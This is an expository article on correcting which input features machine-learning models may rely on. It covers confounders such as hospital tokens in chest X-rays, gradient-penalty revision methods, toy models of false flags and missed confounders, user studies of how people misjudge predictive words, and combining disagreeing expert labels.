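# When Overseers Are Wrong About Which Features a Model May Use

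## How people tell a model which features it may use

Feature-level correction means telling a machine-learning model which properties of its input it may rely on and which it must ignore. It supplements the usual method of training a model on many examples labeled with the right answers. A model trained only on examples can learn to rely on a property that accompanies the right answers in the training data but will not accompany them later. The overseer who corrects the model is usually an annotator, a domain expert or a developer, but can also be another model. If a correction is mistaken, a model that follows it can end up worse than one that nobody corrected.

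Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems and trained neural networks to detect pneumonia. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on images from both scored an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places. (AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5.) On images from Indiana University, which were not used in training, the same network scored 0.815. Ranking the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

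A second network, trained only to identify the hospital from the image, was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the image to mark left or right, and that looks different from site to site. Because the heatmaps come from this second network, they do not prove that the pneumonia network used the token. An experiment provides better evidence that the pneumonia network used the site. The researchers built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. With 5% prevalence at both, the network scored 0.739 on the home hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the home score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641.

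A radiologist who sees such a heatmap has an obvious instruction to give: ignore the token.

### Features, relevant features and confounders

A feature is any property of the input, or any concept inside the model, that can influence the output, such as a pixel, a word, a patient's age or a metal token. A relevant feature is one whose link to the correct answer still holds where the model will be used. A confounder tracks the answer in the training data but not there. Clouding in the lung is relevant to pneumonia anywhere. The metal token is a confounder when the model is used outside the two hospitals, though it would still predict well on the same mix of patients from those hospitals.

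Researchers also call confounders "spurious" or "shortcut" features, but they don't all mean the same thing by these terms. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label but is associated with it in the data. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (2024), Bell and Wang sorted 287 papers by what the writers thought was wrong with a spurious correlation. In 44% of the papers, the objection was that the correlation fails on new data, in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it does harm, and in 18% that a human would not use it. A paper could count more than once. Only 12 papers used the statistician's definition, a correlation that is not causal. Defining a confounder by where the model is used puts that definition in the 44% group. Bell and Wang object that writers in this group rarely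 specify which new data they mean, and because every correlation fails on some conceivable data, "spurious" means little without that information.

"Confounder" has an older meaning in causal inference that can mislead readers who know it. According to Ikram (2019), in *The disjunctive cause criterion by VanderWeele*, a confounder is a common cause of the exposure and the outcome, and one remedy is to control for it by adding it to the regression. *Principles of confounder selection* (VanderWeele, 2019) proposes controlling for every covariate that causes the exposure, the outcome or both, apart from known instrumental variables. An epidemiologist therefore puts the confounder into the model, whereas an overseer tries to take it out. In the X-ray case, the epidemiologist's confounder would be the hospital, not the token, because the hospital determines both how the token looks and what share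 of patients have pneumonia.

### The correction loop

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes the process as an algorithm that repeats four steps. The algorithm starts with a model already fitted to some annotated examples.

1. Select. The system picks an example that nobody has annotated yet, at random or because the model is unsure about it.
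2. Explain. The model makes its prediction, and an explanation method estimates what the prediction depended on. For an image the result is usually a heatmap.
3. Obtain feedback. The overseer looks at the input, the prediction and the explanation, and corrects the label, the explanation or both. A correction to the explanation usually takes the form of a mask, an annotation of which parts of the input the model should ignore or should use.
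4. Revise. The example joins the annotated set, a revision method changes the model to fit the feedback, and the loop starts again until the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

The explanation step matters because a label can correct only a wrong prediction. If the network uses the token to classify a sick patient as sick, an overseer who sees only the prediction will approve it.

Most feedback in this loop tells the model what not to use. Friedrich and colleagues say this is because people find it easier to point at wrong evidence than to say what the right evidence is, partly because the irrelevant area of an image is usually much larger than the relevant one. Rewarding the right area also does not guarantee that the model stops using the confounder. Four of the six revision methods in their study use penalties.

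The loop also works on text. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) describes an early example in which Ribeiro and colleagues had a classifier sort newsgroup posts by topic. The posts were full of accidental clues, such as the punctuation habits of frequent contributors. Crowdworkers looked at explanations for ten predictions and picked out words that should not have mattered. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. They did this three times, and the classifier generalised better after each round. Deleting a word bans it completely, because the model can no longer learn from it. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) uses a less strict system as its running example, an email sorter called EluciDebug that lets users raise or lower a word's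 weight. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) applies the same loop to bias in models that classify gender from images.

Developers often act as overseers themselves. They may need doctors to oversee a model that uses medical records, and end users can take over the role after the model is released. Four of the 15 studies in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey simulated the feedback instead of collecting it from people.

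Designers of these systems tend to decide in advance how far to trust the overseer. Teso and colleagues note that when domain experts edit a model directly, researchers typically assume that the feedback is of high quality and use it to constrain the model. They also list design principles by Kulesza and colleagues, one of which is that a system should always honour feedback, because people who see their corrections disregarded may stop giving them. This is sensible advice about users, but a system that follows it must also honour wrong corrections. Another principle is that changes should be easy to reverse, which helps only after somebody has noticed the mistake.

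### The "right for the right reasons" loss

The revision step needs a way to turn a mask into a change in the model. Much of the later work builds on *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017), which explains a model's predictions using the input gradient. This gradient measures how much a slight change in each input value would change the model's output. If a pixel's gradient is near zero, small changes to that pixel hardly affect the prediction. So if the overseer says that a pixel should not matter, training can push its gradient towards zero.

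The overseer's judgement enters as a table A of zeros and ones, with a row for each example and a column for each input feature. A one means "this feature should be irrelevant to this example". Training then minimises

L = −Σ y · log ŷ + λ · Σ (A · ∂(Σ log ŷ)/∂x)² + λ₂ · Σ θ²

The first term is the ordinary prediction loss, which is small when the model gives high probability ŷ to the correct class y. The second term takes the gradient of the log probabilities, summed over the classes, with respect to each input value x. It keeps only the gradients that the mask A marks, squares them and adds them up. The third term is a standard penalty on large parameters θ. The penalty strength λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. The second term is zero for any example whose mask is all zeros, so an overseer can annotate only a few examples.

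Ross and colleagues penalised gradients in the wrong places and did not try to enlarge them in the right ones, because even a relevant input should have a small gradient when the model is far from changing its mind, and nobody knows beforehand how large it ought to be. They also considered deleting the marked features outright. They decided against it on the ground that the entries in a mask "may be imprecise even if they are human-provided". The founding paper of the method thus already allowed for a fallible overseer, and λ was the allowance. (They mostly used λ = 1000, which made the first two terms similar in size; how to choose it when the mask may be wrong is a harder matter.)

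For their main demonstration, the researchers put a small grey square in a random corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The shade of the square encoded the digit in training but was random in the test. A network had 96% test accuracy on the plain images. On the altered images, its accuracy was 99.6% in training and 55% in the test. With a mask over the squares, test accuracy returned to the level for plain images.

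The mask in that experiment was exactly right, because the people who drew it had planted the squares. But even with a correct mask, a model's heatmap can come to match the mask while its behaviour barely changes. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, write all these methods as prediction loss plus λ times an explanation loss, which measures the disagreement between the model's explanation and the overseer's annotation. They then planted shortcuts in pictures of clothing and trained networks with correct masks. Constraining the explanation moved up to 14 percentage points more of its weight onto the clothing, on average, while accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points.

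### False flags and missed confounders

An overseer commits a false flag by marking a relevant feature as a confounder, and the opposite error, a missed confounder, by leaving a real one unmarked. For example, a radiologist commits a false flag by masking a faint shadow at the edge of the lung, thinking it is a scanner artefact, when it is early pneumonia.

Overseers can easily miss a confounder because they first have to notice the feature. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency-department X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). They saw why only afterwards, when they went through images by hand. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

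People can also miss part of a confounder. Suppose the radiologist masks the token perfectly on every image. The mask would cover only the part of the confounder that a person can see, and a model could still identify the hospital from most of the rest of the image, because image processing and compression leave traces throughout it. Zech and colleagues divided each image into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty.

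The distribution of errors matters as well as their number. Random errors are unrelated to the content being judged, as when an annotator's hand slips or a tired annotator skips an image. Structured errors follow some feature of the content, so a model can learn them. If annotators overlook the token whenever it lies over a dark background, a flexible enough network can learn to ignore the token on light backgrounds but keep using it on dark ones.

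Shared assumptions are a likely source of structured error. Bell and Wang observe that computer-vision researchers commonly treat the object in the foreground as relevant and everything behind it as spurious. One group counted the flowers around insects as spurious because a flower is not part of an insect. An overseer who follows this rule will mask the background in every picture. That is right for a test that deliberately puts water birds on land, but wrong for a birdwatcher's app, where water birds will mostly appear on water. For the app, the overseer would falsely flag the background in every image, and hiring more annotators with the same training would only repeat the error.

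Learning theorists have mostly counted teachers' errors without studying their pattern. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025) reviews a line of work on learners that receive both features and labels from a teacher. In a 2020 version by Dasgupta and Sabato, the teacher may break the protocol's rules, and the limit on the learner's mistakes depends on how many rounds this happens in. That number is the same whether the teacher makes ten unrelated errors or repeats one error ten times.

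### A toy model of both errors

A model with one doubtful feature, z, is enough to quantify the two errors. The feature has unit variance and is independent of everything else in the input. In the training data, the correct answer rises by 0.5 for each unit of z. The weight of z in use is also 0.5 if z is relevant, but 0 if z is a confounder.

The model predicts with a weight w on z, and the gradient of its output with respect to z is simply w. A "right for the right reasons" penalty on z is therefore λw². Leaving out the parts that do not involve z, training minimises

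(0.5 − w)² + λw²

and setting the derivative to zero gives w = 0.5/(1+λ). With no penalty the model learns the full 0.5. With λ = 1 it learns 0.25, and as λ grows without limit w goes to 0, which is a hard ban. The extra squared error in use, compared with a model that has the correct weight, is the squared difference between w and the weight in use.

| | z is relevant (weight in use 0.5) | z is a confounder (weight in use 0) |
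|---|---|---|
| Hard ban (w = 0) | 0.25, a false flag | 0 |
| No ban (w = 0.5) | 0 | 0.25, a missed confounder |

Each mistake carries a penalty of 0.25, and correct choices carry none. The two penalties are equal because, in this set-up, the weight in use is either the training weight or zero. In a hospital, the two mistakes will rarely be equally bad.

The toy model's results also depend heavily on z being independent, whereas real features have substitutes. Ross and colleagues built tiny images in which two separate rules both gave the right class, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Their network always learned the corner rule until they masked the corners, and then it learned the top-row rule. The corner rule was also valid in the test, so the mask was in effect a deliberate false flag, but the network could use the top-row rule instead. With few training examples,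 though, masking the corners lowered accuracy. In the X-ray case, substitutes can undo a correct flag, because other traces of the hospital can replace a masked token. The toy model leaves out both effects.

A few accidental flags can sharply reduce the weight on a relevant feature. Suppose z is relevant, and the overseer flags it by accident on a fraction q of the examples. The average penalty is then qλw², and the model learns w = 0.5/(1+qλ). With λ = 100 and accidental flags on 5% of the examples, w is 0.083, five-sixths lower than it would be without them. The other 95% of examples add no penalty, but they don't offset the penalty from the flagged ones. In a real network, Ross and colleagues found that masks on 50 images, 0.2% of the data, were enough to switch the network from one rule to the other, provided that every training batch included annotated images.

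### Asthma, pneumonia and the purpose of the model

In the toy model somebody has already decided whether z is relevant. The best-known case in this literature shows that the data cannot decide it. In the mid-1990s a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of the systems learned a rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explained why the rule was true. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. A model that had learned this pattern and then decided admissions might have sent asthmatics home. (Ross and colleagues retell the story as a prediction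 of readmission to hospital. The original concerned deaths.)

The project's most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. The team chose logistic regression anyway, because anyone could find its weight on asthma and change it. They knew ways to repair the asthma problem in the network, but they could not see what else it had learned. Their caution looks justified. When Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer, readable kind of model to 14,199 patients from the project, they found the asthma pattern again, along with two that nobody had recognised in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. The researchers suspected the same cause, early and aggressive care, but wanted to investigate further before editing either pattern. If they were right, these confounders had gone unnoticed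 in the data for two decades.

An overseer should flag asthma when the model is used for hospital admissions. But Caruana (2017) points out in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that an insurance company might use the same predictions to set prices and reserves. The insurer wants to know who will die given the care that people actually receive, and the asthma pattern makes the model more accurate for that purpose, so the same flag would be wrong. In a panel discussion printed in the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana said that every model ever trained on medical data has learned half a dozen patterns like this, which are "statistically true in the data" but wrong for the intended use.

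"Where the model will be used" can also refer to a stage in a patient's care. Zech and colleagues mention X-rays of collapsed lungs, which often show the chest tube used to treat them. A model could learn to detect the tube, and because doctors everywhere insert such tubes, it might pass tests at many outside hospitals. But it could miss patients in an emergency department who have not had a tube inserted yet.

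Asthma also shows a limit of the mask. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so for admissions its weight should have the opposite sign from the one in the data. Caruana and colleagues could set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk, but a mask of zeros and ones can express only the first option. In the toy model, if the weight in use were −0.5, the loss would be 1.0 from leaving z alone and 0.25 from a hard ban. The ban removes most of the damage but discards a real warning sign. Ross and colleagues listed, as a possible extension of their method, annotations that specify the direction of an effect. Caruana advises keeping such variables in the data and editing what the model has learned from them.

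## How often people misjudge features

Doctors recognised the asthma rule as dangerous because they knew how hospitals treat asthmatics who catch pneumonia. Many overseers know much less and have to guess why a feature matters to the model. Most experiments on how well people guess use text classifiers, because anyone can form an opinion about a word. Raghavan and Allan, in *An InterActive Algorithm For Asking And Incorporating Feature Feedback*, were optimistic that people can easily guess which words indicate a topic. Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, later described the evidence as mixed on whether feedback on features improves a model, but saw agreement that it takes less work than labelling examples to reach a similar result.

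### Words that predict against intuition

In reviews of car products, the word "fit" predicts a negative review because buyers take a good fit for granted and mention it mainly when a part doesn't fit. "Problems" predicts a positive review because satisfied buyers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, tested whether people can tell that such words are good evidence.

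They trained simple classifiers to separate five-star from one-star Amazon reviews, using 200,000 reviews for each of five product categories. They then picked words that had among the largest weights but whose apparent meaning suggested the wrong rating or neither rating clearly. They kept a word only if the classifier did significantly worse without it. The right answer to "should the AI system treat this word as strong evidence?" was therefore always yes, but the participants did not know that.

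The study had 300 participants, who judged four such words each. The 50 who worked without any help chose the right sentiment 50% of the time, which is what guessing would give. They chose the right sentiment and also said that the system should use the word in only 25% of cases, again the same as guessing. So half the time that they chose the right sentiment, they wanted the system to ignore the word, which makes at least a quarter of all their judgements false flags. The share would be higher if they also rejected words whose sentiment they got wrong, but Qu and colleagues do not report whether they did.

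These rates apply to words that the researchers chose because they are misleading. People would do far better on "great" or "terrible", but an overseer has little reason to flag those words. Overseers question the features that look out of place, and some of those are relevant.

People wrongly flag unintuitive words because they judge a word by its meaning, whereas the classifier's weight on it reflects when reviewers choose to mention it. Qu and colleagues asked participants to explain their choices and collected 3,447 explanations. Of these, 3,030 were example sentences containing the word. Only 56 considered why a reviewer would mention the thing at all, which is the reasoning needed to explain "fit". People can also invent reasons for accepting a feature. In an experiment Qu and colleagues cite, Schuff and others highlighted random words in reviews as if they were important, and participants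 made up explanations for them.

A word's relevance can also depend on the type of product. "Minutes" predicts a positive review of car products ("5 minutes to install") but a negative review of pet products, where it usually describes how soon something broke. If a company used the car classifier on reviews of pet products, an overseer would be right to flag "minutes".

The other 250 participants had one or two aids. The first was a pie chart of the label distribution, showing how many of the training reviews containing the word were positive and how many negative. The second was a list of 25 positive and 25 negative example reviews. The third showed common phrases containing the word, up to five for each sentiment. Qu and colleagues report the effects as statistical comparisons with the group that had no aid:

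| Aid | More often right about the sentiment | More often right about the sentiment and about using the word | More often gave valid explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label distribution | Yes | Yes | No |
| Examples | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phrase patterns | Yes | Not quite (p = 0.056) | Yes |
| Examples and distribution | Yes | Yes | No |
| Patterns and distribution | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The only aid that helped on all three measures combined phrase patterns with the distribution. None of the aids made people more confident. Average confidence stayed near the middle of the scale whether or not people were guessing, so a system could not have used it to distinguish good feedback from bad.

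The label distribution is a risky aid for an overseer who is looking for confounders. A pie chart shows that a feature goes with one label in the training data, but both confounders and relevant features do that. In the X-ray case, a chart for the metal token would show much more pneumonia with Mount Sinai's token than with the NIH's, and a radiologist who saw it might leave the token alone. The correct answer was yes for every word in the experiment, so an aid that merely made people say yes more often would have scored well. Qu and colleagues warn that people who see only the numbers may accept a feature without understanding why it predicts. Ghai and colleagues found a related danger in the usual correction loop, where seeing the model's explanation anchored annotators to the model's judgement. That could prevent some false flags, but it could also lead people to miss confounders.

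### Overfitting through one edit at a time

Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, measured how people's judgements about features affect a working model. They recruited 25 people who had taken machine-learning courses or built models, and gave each a classifier of film reviews, trained on 400 reviews with about 6,460 words and phrases as features. Participants judged the 56 most informative words one by one. For each word, the screen showed examples of its use and the model's F1 scores with and without it, calculated on a development set of 100 reviews kept aside to guide decisions. F1 combines the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases that it finds, and a perfect score is 1. If a participant called a word irrelevant, the system deleted it and retrained the model at once.

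On average, participants deleted 28.3 of the 56 words. They saw their models' F1 on the development set rise from 0.767 to 0.807, but on 2,500 reviews not used in the editing, it fell from 0.774 to 0.763. Wu and colleagues report that this fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). With 25 participants, the standard deviation they give, 0.019, looks too small to produce that p-value, so the evidence of harm may be somewhat stronger than the test implies.

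The development scores were a poor guide because they were based on only 100 reviews. Keeping or deleting one word out of thousands moved the score by 0.04 to 0.05 on average. An accuracy of 0.77 measured on 100 reviews has a standard error of about 0.04 from sampling alone, so much of this movement was probably chance. If a word has no real effect, and the measured difference between the two versions is noise with standard deviation s, a person who always keeps the better-scoring version will gain an average of 0.4s on the development set and nothing on new reviews. This happens because the person uses the same 100 reviews to choose the edits and to evaluate them, which a statistical model of the user can help to correct.

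The participants did not follow the scores closely, either. The scores favoured deleting 25.8 words on average, and 14.2 of these were among the 28.3 that people deleted. Picking words at random would have produced an overlap of about 13. In a companion experiment, 100 crowdworkers judged 56 words with invented scores, which Wu and colleagues had balanced so that they often contradicted the word's meaning. For instance, "amazing" came with a score of 52 if the model used it and 94 if it did not. The researchers fitted this equation to the answers:

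log-odds of "relevant" = −1.30 + 1.06 · ΔS + 3.46 · |P| − 0.62 · ΔS · |P|

Here ΔS is the score advantage of keeping the word, and |P| is the strength of its positive or negative meaning according to a dictionary, both rescaled for comparison. The negative constant means that people called a word irrelevant by default. Strength of meaning had about three times the influence of the score advantage, and the equation for the practitioners was almost the same (3.27 against 1.10). Training in machine learning made people more consistent with one another but did not change how they weighed the evidence. People who judge words mainly by emotional meaning will discard useful neutral ones, and the error is structured because nearly everyone judges this way.

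Both groups took longer over words whose meaning and score disagreed. Response time might therefore help a system find judgements worth checking. Stated confidence did not help with this in the study by Qu and colleagues.

Wu and colleagues then simulated the same kind of editing 97,200 times. Their artificial users accepted or rejected edits based on the word's emotional strength, the development score or the mixture the practitioners had shown. The simulations covered three ways of editing, three collections of text (film reviews, tweets and emails), three sizes of data set, three learning algorithms and four strengths of regularisation, the general penalty that keeps a model simple. Each combination ran 100 times, and each run ended once the artificial user had rejected 1,000 edits in a row.

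None of the three decision rules reliably changed F1 on new data. Editing helped on average with 500 examples, had no clear effect with 1,000, and did harm with 5,000. Extreme regularisation also made the edits appear useful, but only because the models were so poor to begin with. One simple explanation is that a model trained on few examples has many badly estimated weights, so removing some does little harm, while a model trained on thousands has already learned how useful most words are, and deleting a word discards that information.

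The system in these experiments applied every deletion in full. Wu and colleagues suggest that treating feedback as a soft constraint might limit the damage. They do not claim that their results extend beyond selecting word features in tasks like these.

### Where people's judgements helped

The clearest success is the newsgroup experiment from the previous section, in which crowdworkers deleted accidental clues from the training data of a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The original classifier was right on 94.0% of unseen posts, but on only 57.3% of web pages about the same subjects. A version that the researchers cleaned by hand scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Crowdworkers who knew nothing about machine learning, and had never seen the web pages, also produced classifiers that did much better on the pages than the original.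 Three rounds of deletions took about 11 minutes in all. With the better of two methods for choosing which predictions to show, the workers deleted about 200 words, 174 of which were each picked by at least half of them.

These clues were easy to judge because a word's meaning was a good guide to whether it was relevant. Nobody thinks that a frequent contributor's name or a fragment of a message header makes a post atheist. Qu and colleagues, however, had picked words whose meaning was a misleading guide to their relevance.

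The two experiments also differed in their test data. The hand-cleaned classifier lost more than five points of accuracy on the newsgroup posts, and the benefit of cleaning appeared only on the web pages. Wu and colleagues tested their models on reviews from the same collection as the training data, where a confounder is still predictive, so deleting it would look like a mistake. Their study can show the harm from false flags and overfitting, but it can hardly show any benefit from catching a confounder.

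People can also help when no artefact is involved, if the model has few labelled examples. Raghavan, Madani and Jones, in *InterActive Feature Selection*, asked eight people, six of them graduate students, which words would help to sort documents by topic. For each of five topics, they took the 20 words or phrases that were most informative when measured on the whole labelled collection, and mixed them with much less informative ones. Participants saw the words or phrases one at a time and marked each as relevant or as "not relevant/don't know".

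People found 65% of the top 20 words, and 58% of the words they marked were in the top 20. For a classifier trained on 50 labelled documents, the figures were 38% and 35%. People took an average of 2.8 seconds to judge a word and 14.3 seconds to judge a document. The 35% of top words that people did not mark is the closest figure in these studies to a false-flag rate for ordinary informative words, but it includes every "don't know" answer.

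The system that used these judgements was forgiving. It multiplied the words that people had marked by ten and left the rest as they were, because the researchers did not want to erase words that someone had wrongly passed over. They replayed the stored judgements to the classifier as it learned, and compared F1 with and without them:

| Topic | 7 labelled documents: without → with feedback | 22 labelled documents: without → with feedback |
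|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 → 0.60 | 0.63 → 0.70 |
| Company earnings | 0.61 → 0.73 | 0.80 → 0.86 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 → 0.60 | 0.71 → 0.73 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 → 0.60 | 0.08 → 0.58 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 → 0.29 | 0.32 → 0.49 |

By 22 documents the gain had shrunk for four of the five topics, and for cars and motorcycles it had almost disappeared. A person knows at once that "Mitch" is the word that matters for finding documents about Hurricane Mitch, while a model with a handful of examples has to spread its weight over many words. *Active Learning with Feedback on Features and Instances* (Raghavan, Madani and Jones, 2006) reports that "storm" appears in 50% of the documents about Mitch, but also in 75% of those about another hurricane, George. "Mitch" appears in 42% of the Mitch documents and none of the George documents.

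The same researchers measured how many features a model needs by letting a program with access to all the labels choose them. With seven labelled documents from one collection of newsgroup posts, the average F1 was 0.07 with all the features and 0.22 with the best subset, which contained about 48. With 1,000 labelled documents, the full set gave better scores. Removing features therefore does more harm as the data grow, which agrees with the simulations by Wu and colleagues.

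Das, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *End-User Feature Labeling*, tested the same idea on 43 people who had no background in machine learning. Each had 12 minutes to read 24 labelled newsgroup posts on four subjects and highlight any text that seemed typical of its subject. Every algorithm that used the full set of highlights did better than its version without them. But the participants' choices gave F1 scores up to about ten points lower than ideal choices made by a program that knew all the labels.

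The participants favoured words closely related to the subject, such as "sale" for the sale notices, but relatedness accounted for only 4% of the variation in how informative their chosen features were. Nobody chose "writes", the program's top word for the medical posts, though they may not have been wrong to leave it out. In newsgroups, a line such as "Smith writes" usually introduces a quotation from an earlier message, so the word probably marked posts that were replies. It would be of little use to the model on medical web pages. Das and colleagues, like Raghavan and colleagues, graded people against the words that best predict the labels in one collection. This method counts a confounder as a correct answer and penalises an overseer who leaves it out.

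### Recent studies, and language models as judges

Recent work suggests that newer tools still give people too little context. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), participants used a tool to inspect features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from a text classifier's internal activity. The tool illustrated each feature with snippets of text, some of which were too short for participants to understand what the feature represented. Text outside a snippet could also affect whether the feature was active.

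*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) examines how correcting a model affects the people who do it. Participants used a system that sorted passages from computer science and history textbooks, and one group could change which words the system highlighted as its reasons. The research questions concern trust, perceived accuracy and perceived relevance, so the study does not address how often the corrections were right.

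People can stop relying on a bad cue if they find out that it has failed. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants tried to pick out the machine-written text in each pair. Those who were told after each answer whether they were right scored 65.1%, compared with 55.4% for the others. Several people without feedback were consistently wrong, probably because they stuck to a mistaken strategy, but nobody with feedback was. An overseer who flags a feature seldom gets such a clear answer. The practitioners in Wu and colleagues' study got a score for every word, but the score was noisy, and they rated its importance at only 1.96 out of 5.

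A language model used as an overseer can make the same errors as a person. Qu and colleagues used a language model called BART to find the misleading words for their study. BART's estimates of how likely each of 600 words was to be positive in a product review correlated at 0.91 with people's first impressions. This made it good at detecting words that would confuse people, but as an overseer it would have repeated their misjudgments. Newer models may be more accurate about how reviewers use words, but their agreement with human judges would not by itself show that either was right.

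Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, therefore test a language model's suggestions before acting on them. Their main task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns that are not logically necessary for the task. It writes each as a small piece of code that can check any text for the pattern.
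2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label, and repeat the check on separate data. The word "never", for example, has an odds ratio of 2.86 with contradiction.
3. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern while preserving their meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the classifier was using the pattern.
4. The researchers retrain the last layer of the classifier on data in which the confirmed patterns no longer favour any label.

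The third step confirmed nine of ten candidate patterns for a classifier called BERT and six for RoBERTa, another classifier trained on the same data. Flagging the same pattern can therefore be useful for one model but pointless for another. The step confirmed none of the patterns for sentiment classifiers, and correcting for these unconfirmed patterns did not help.

These tests catch suggestions that are irrelevant to the model, but they do not catch every false flag. The word "problems" could pass them all because it predicts positive reviews, a classifier uses it, and an editor can often remove it without changing the reviewer's verdict. The better evidence that Ravuru and Srivastava flagged the right patterns is that retraining raised accuracy by up to 12.58 percentage points on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat models that rely on shared words.

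## Combining expert judgements that disagree

The people who misjudged "fit" and "problems" had no special knowledge of product reviews. A developer might try to avoid such mistakes by asking experts, or by taking a majority vote of several people. Medical research offers a test of both ideas, because several specialists often judge the same cases and often disagree. In one earlier study, clinical annotators barely agreed on which chest X-ray reports described pneumonia.

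### Eleven consultants and sixty cases

*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) used the judgements of 11 intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital. Each had graded the same 60 cases from A (fairly stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). The cases listed six variables that such doctors use every day: doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline, heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen level and the share of oxygen in the air supplied to the patient.

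Two people will agree on some cases by luck, so researchers report κ (kappa), which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two overseers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, if each answered at their usual rates without looking at the case. Suppose two overseers each flag 20 of 100 features, and their verdicts match on 80 of the 100. Chance alone would give 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so κ is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.375. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means the agreement expected by chance. This measure for two people is called Cohen's κ. Fleiss' κ extends it to a group, using the average agreement over all pairs for p_o and the group's overall answer rates to calculate p_e.

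Fleiss' κ among the consultants was 0.383 for the Glasgow cases. Sylolypavan and colleagues trained a separate model on each consultant's labels and ran all 11 models on 2,600 cases from another intensive-care dataset. Half came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died there. Cohen's κ between pairs of models ranged from −0.01 to 0.48 and averaged 0.255. The models agreed less about the patients who left alive (Fleiss' κ 0.174) than about those who died (0.267).

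The consultants judged patients, not features, so the study provides only indirect evidence about feature judgements. The closest evidence is that the 11 models weighted the six variables differently. This may be because the consultants relied on different variables, but with only 60 cases, a few stray labels can also change the order of the variables in a model.

Majority voting did not help. A model trained on the majority label for each case had an F1 of 0.254 on the outside data. The researchers got a better result by first measuring the learnability of each consultant's labels, or how well a model could reproduce that consultant's grades. These scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.77. A majority vote among only the consultants who scored above 0.7 gave a model an F1 of 0.438, better than almost all the single-consultant models. When the models graded five hourly readings for each patient instead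 of one, the filtered vote was clearly ahead under one scoring rule but only slightly ahead under another.

Some of the improvement may come from the scoring. A model got credit only for giving an A to a patient who left alive or an E to one who died, and any grade in between counted as wrong. Labels that favour the middle of the scale score badly under that rule, even if they are clinically sound.

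Learnability also measures consistency rather than correctness. A consultant who applies a mistaken rule to every patient is easy to learn from and will pass the filter, so the filter removes random errors but keeps systematic ones. One of the most learnable consultants gave the middle grade, C, to 3.3% of the cases, and another gave it to 36.7%. The κ between their models was only 0.27. Sylolypavan and colleagues think such differences may be clinically valid and worth preserving, in which case even the filtered vote discards useful information.

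### What several flags are worth

Suppose 30% of the features overseers examine are confounders, and each overseer flags 80% of the confounders but also 20% of the relevant features. Out of 1,000 features, an overseer will flag 240 of the 300 confounders and 140 of the 700 relevant features, so 240 of the 380 flags, or 63%, will be correct.

The calculation for several overseers is easier in odds. Before anyone looks, the odds that a feature is a confounder are 3 to 7. Each flag multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each overseer who leaves the feature alone divides them by 4. Three flags from independent overseers give odds of 192 to 7, a probability of 96%. If two overseers flag the feature and the third does not, the probability is 63%, the same as after a single flag.

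These figures depend on how common confounders are. If only 5% of the features are confounders, a feature with one flag has a 17% chance of being one, and a feature with three independent flags has a 77% chance.

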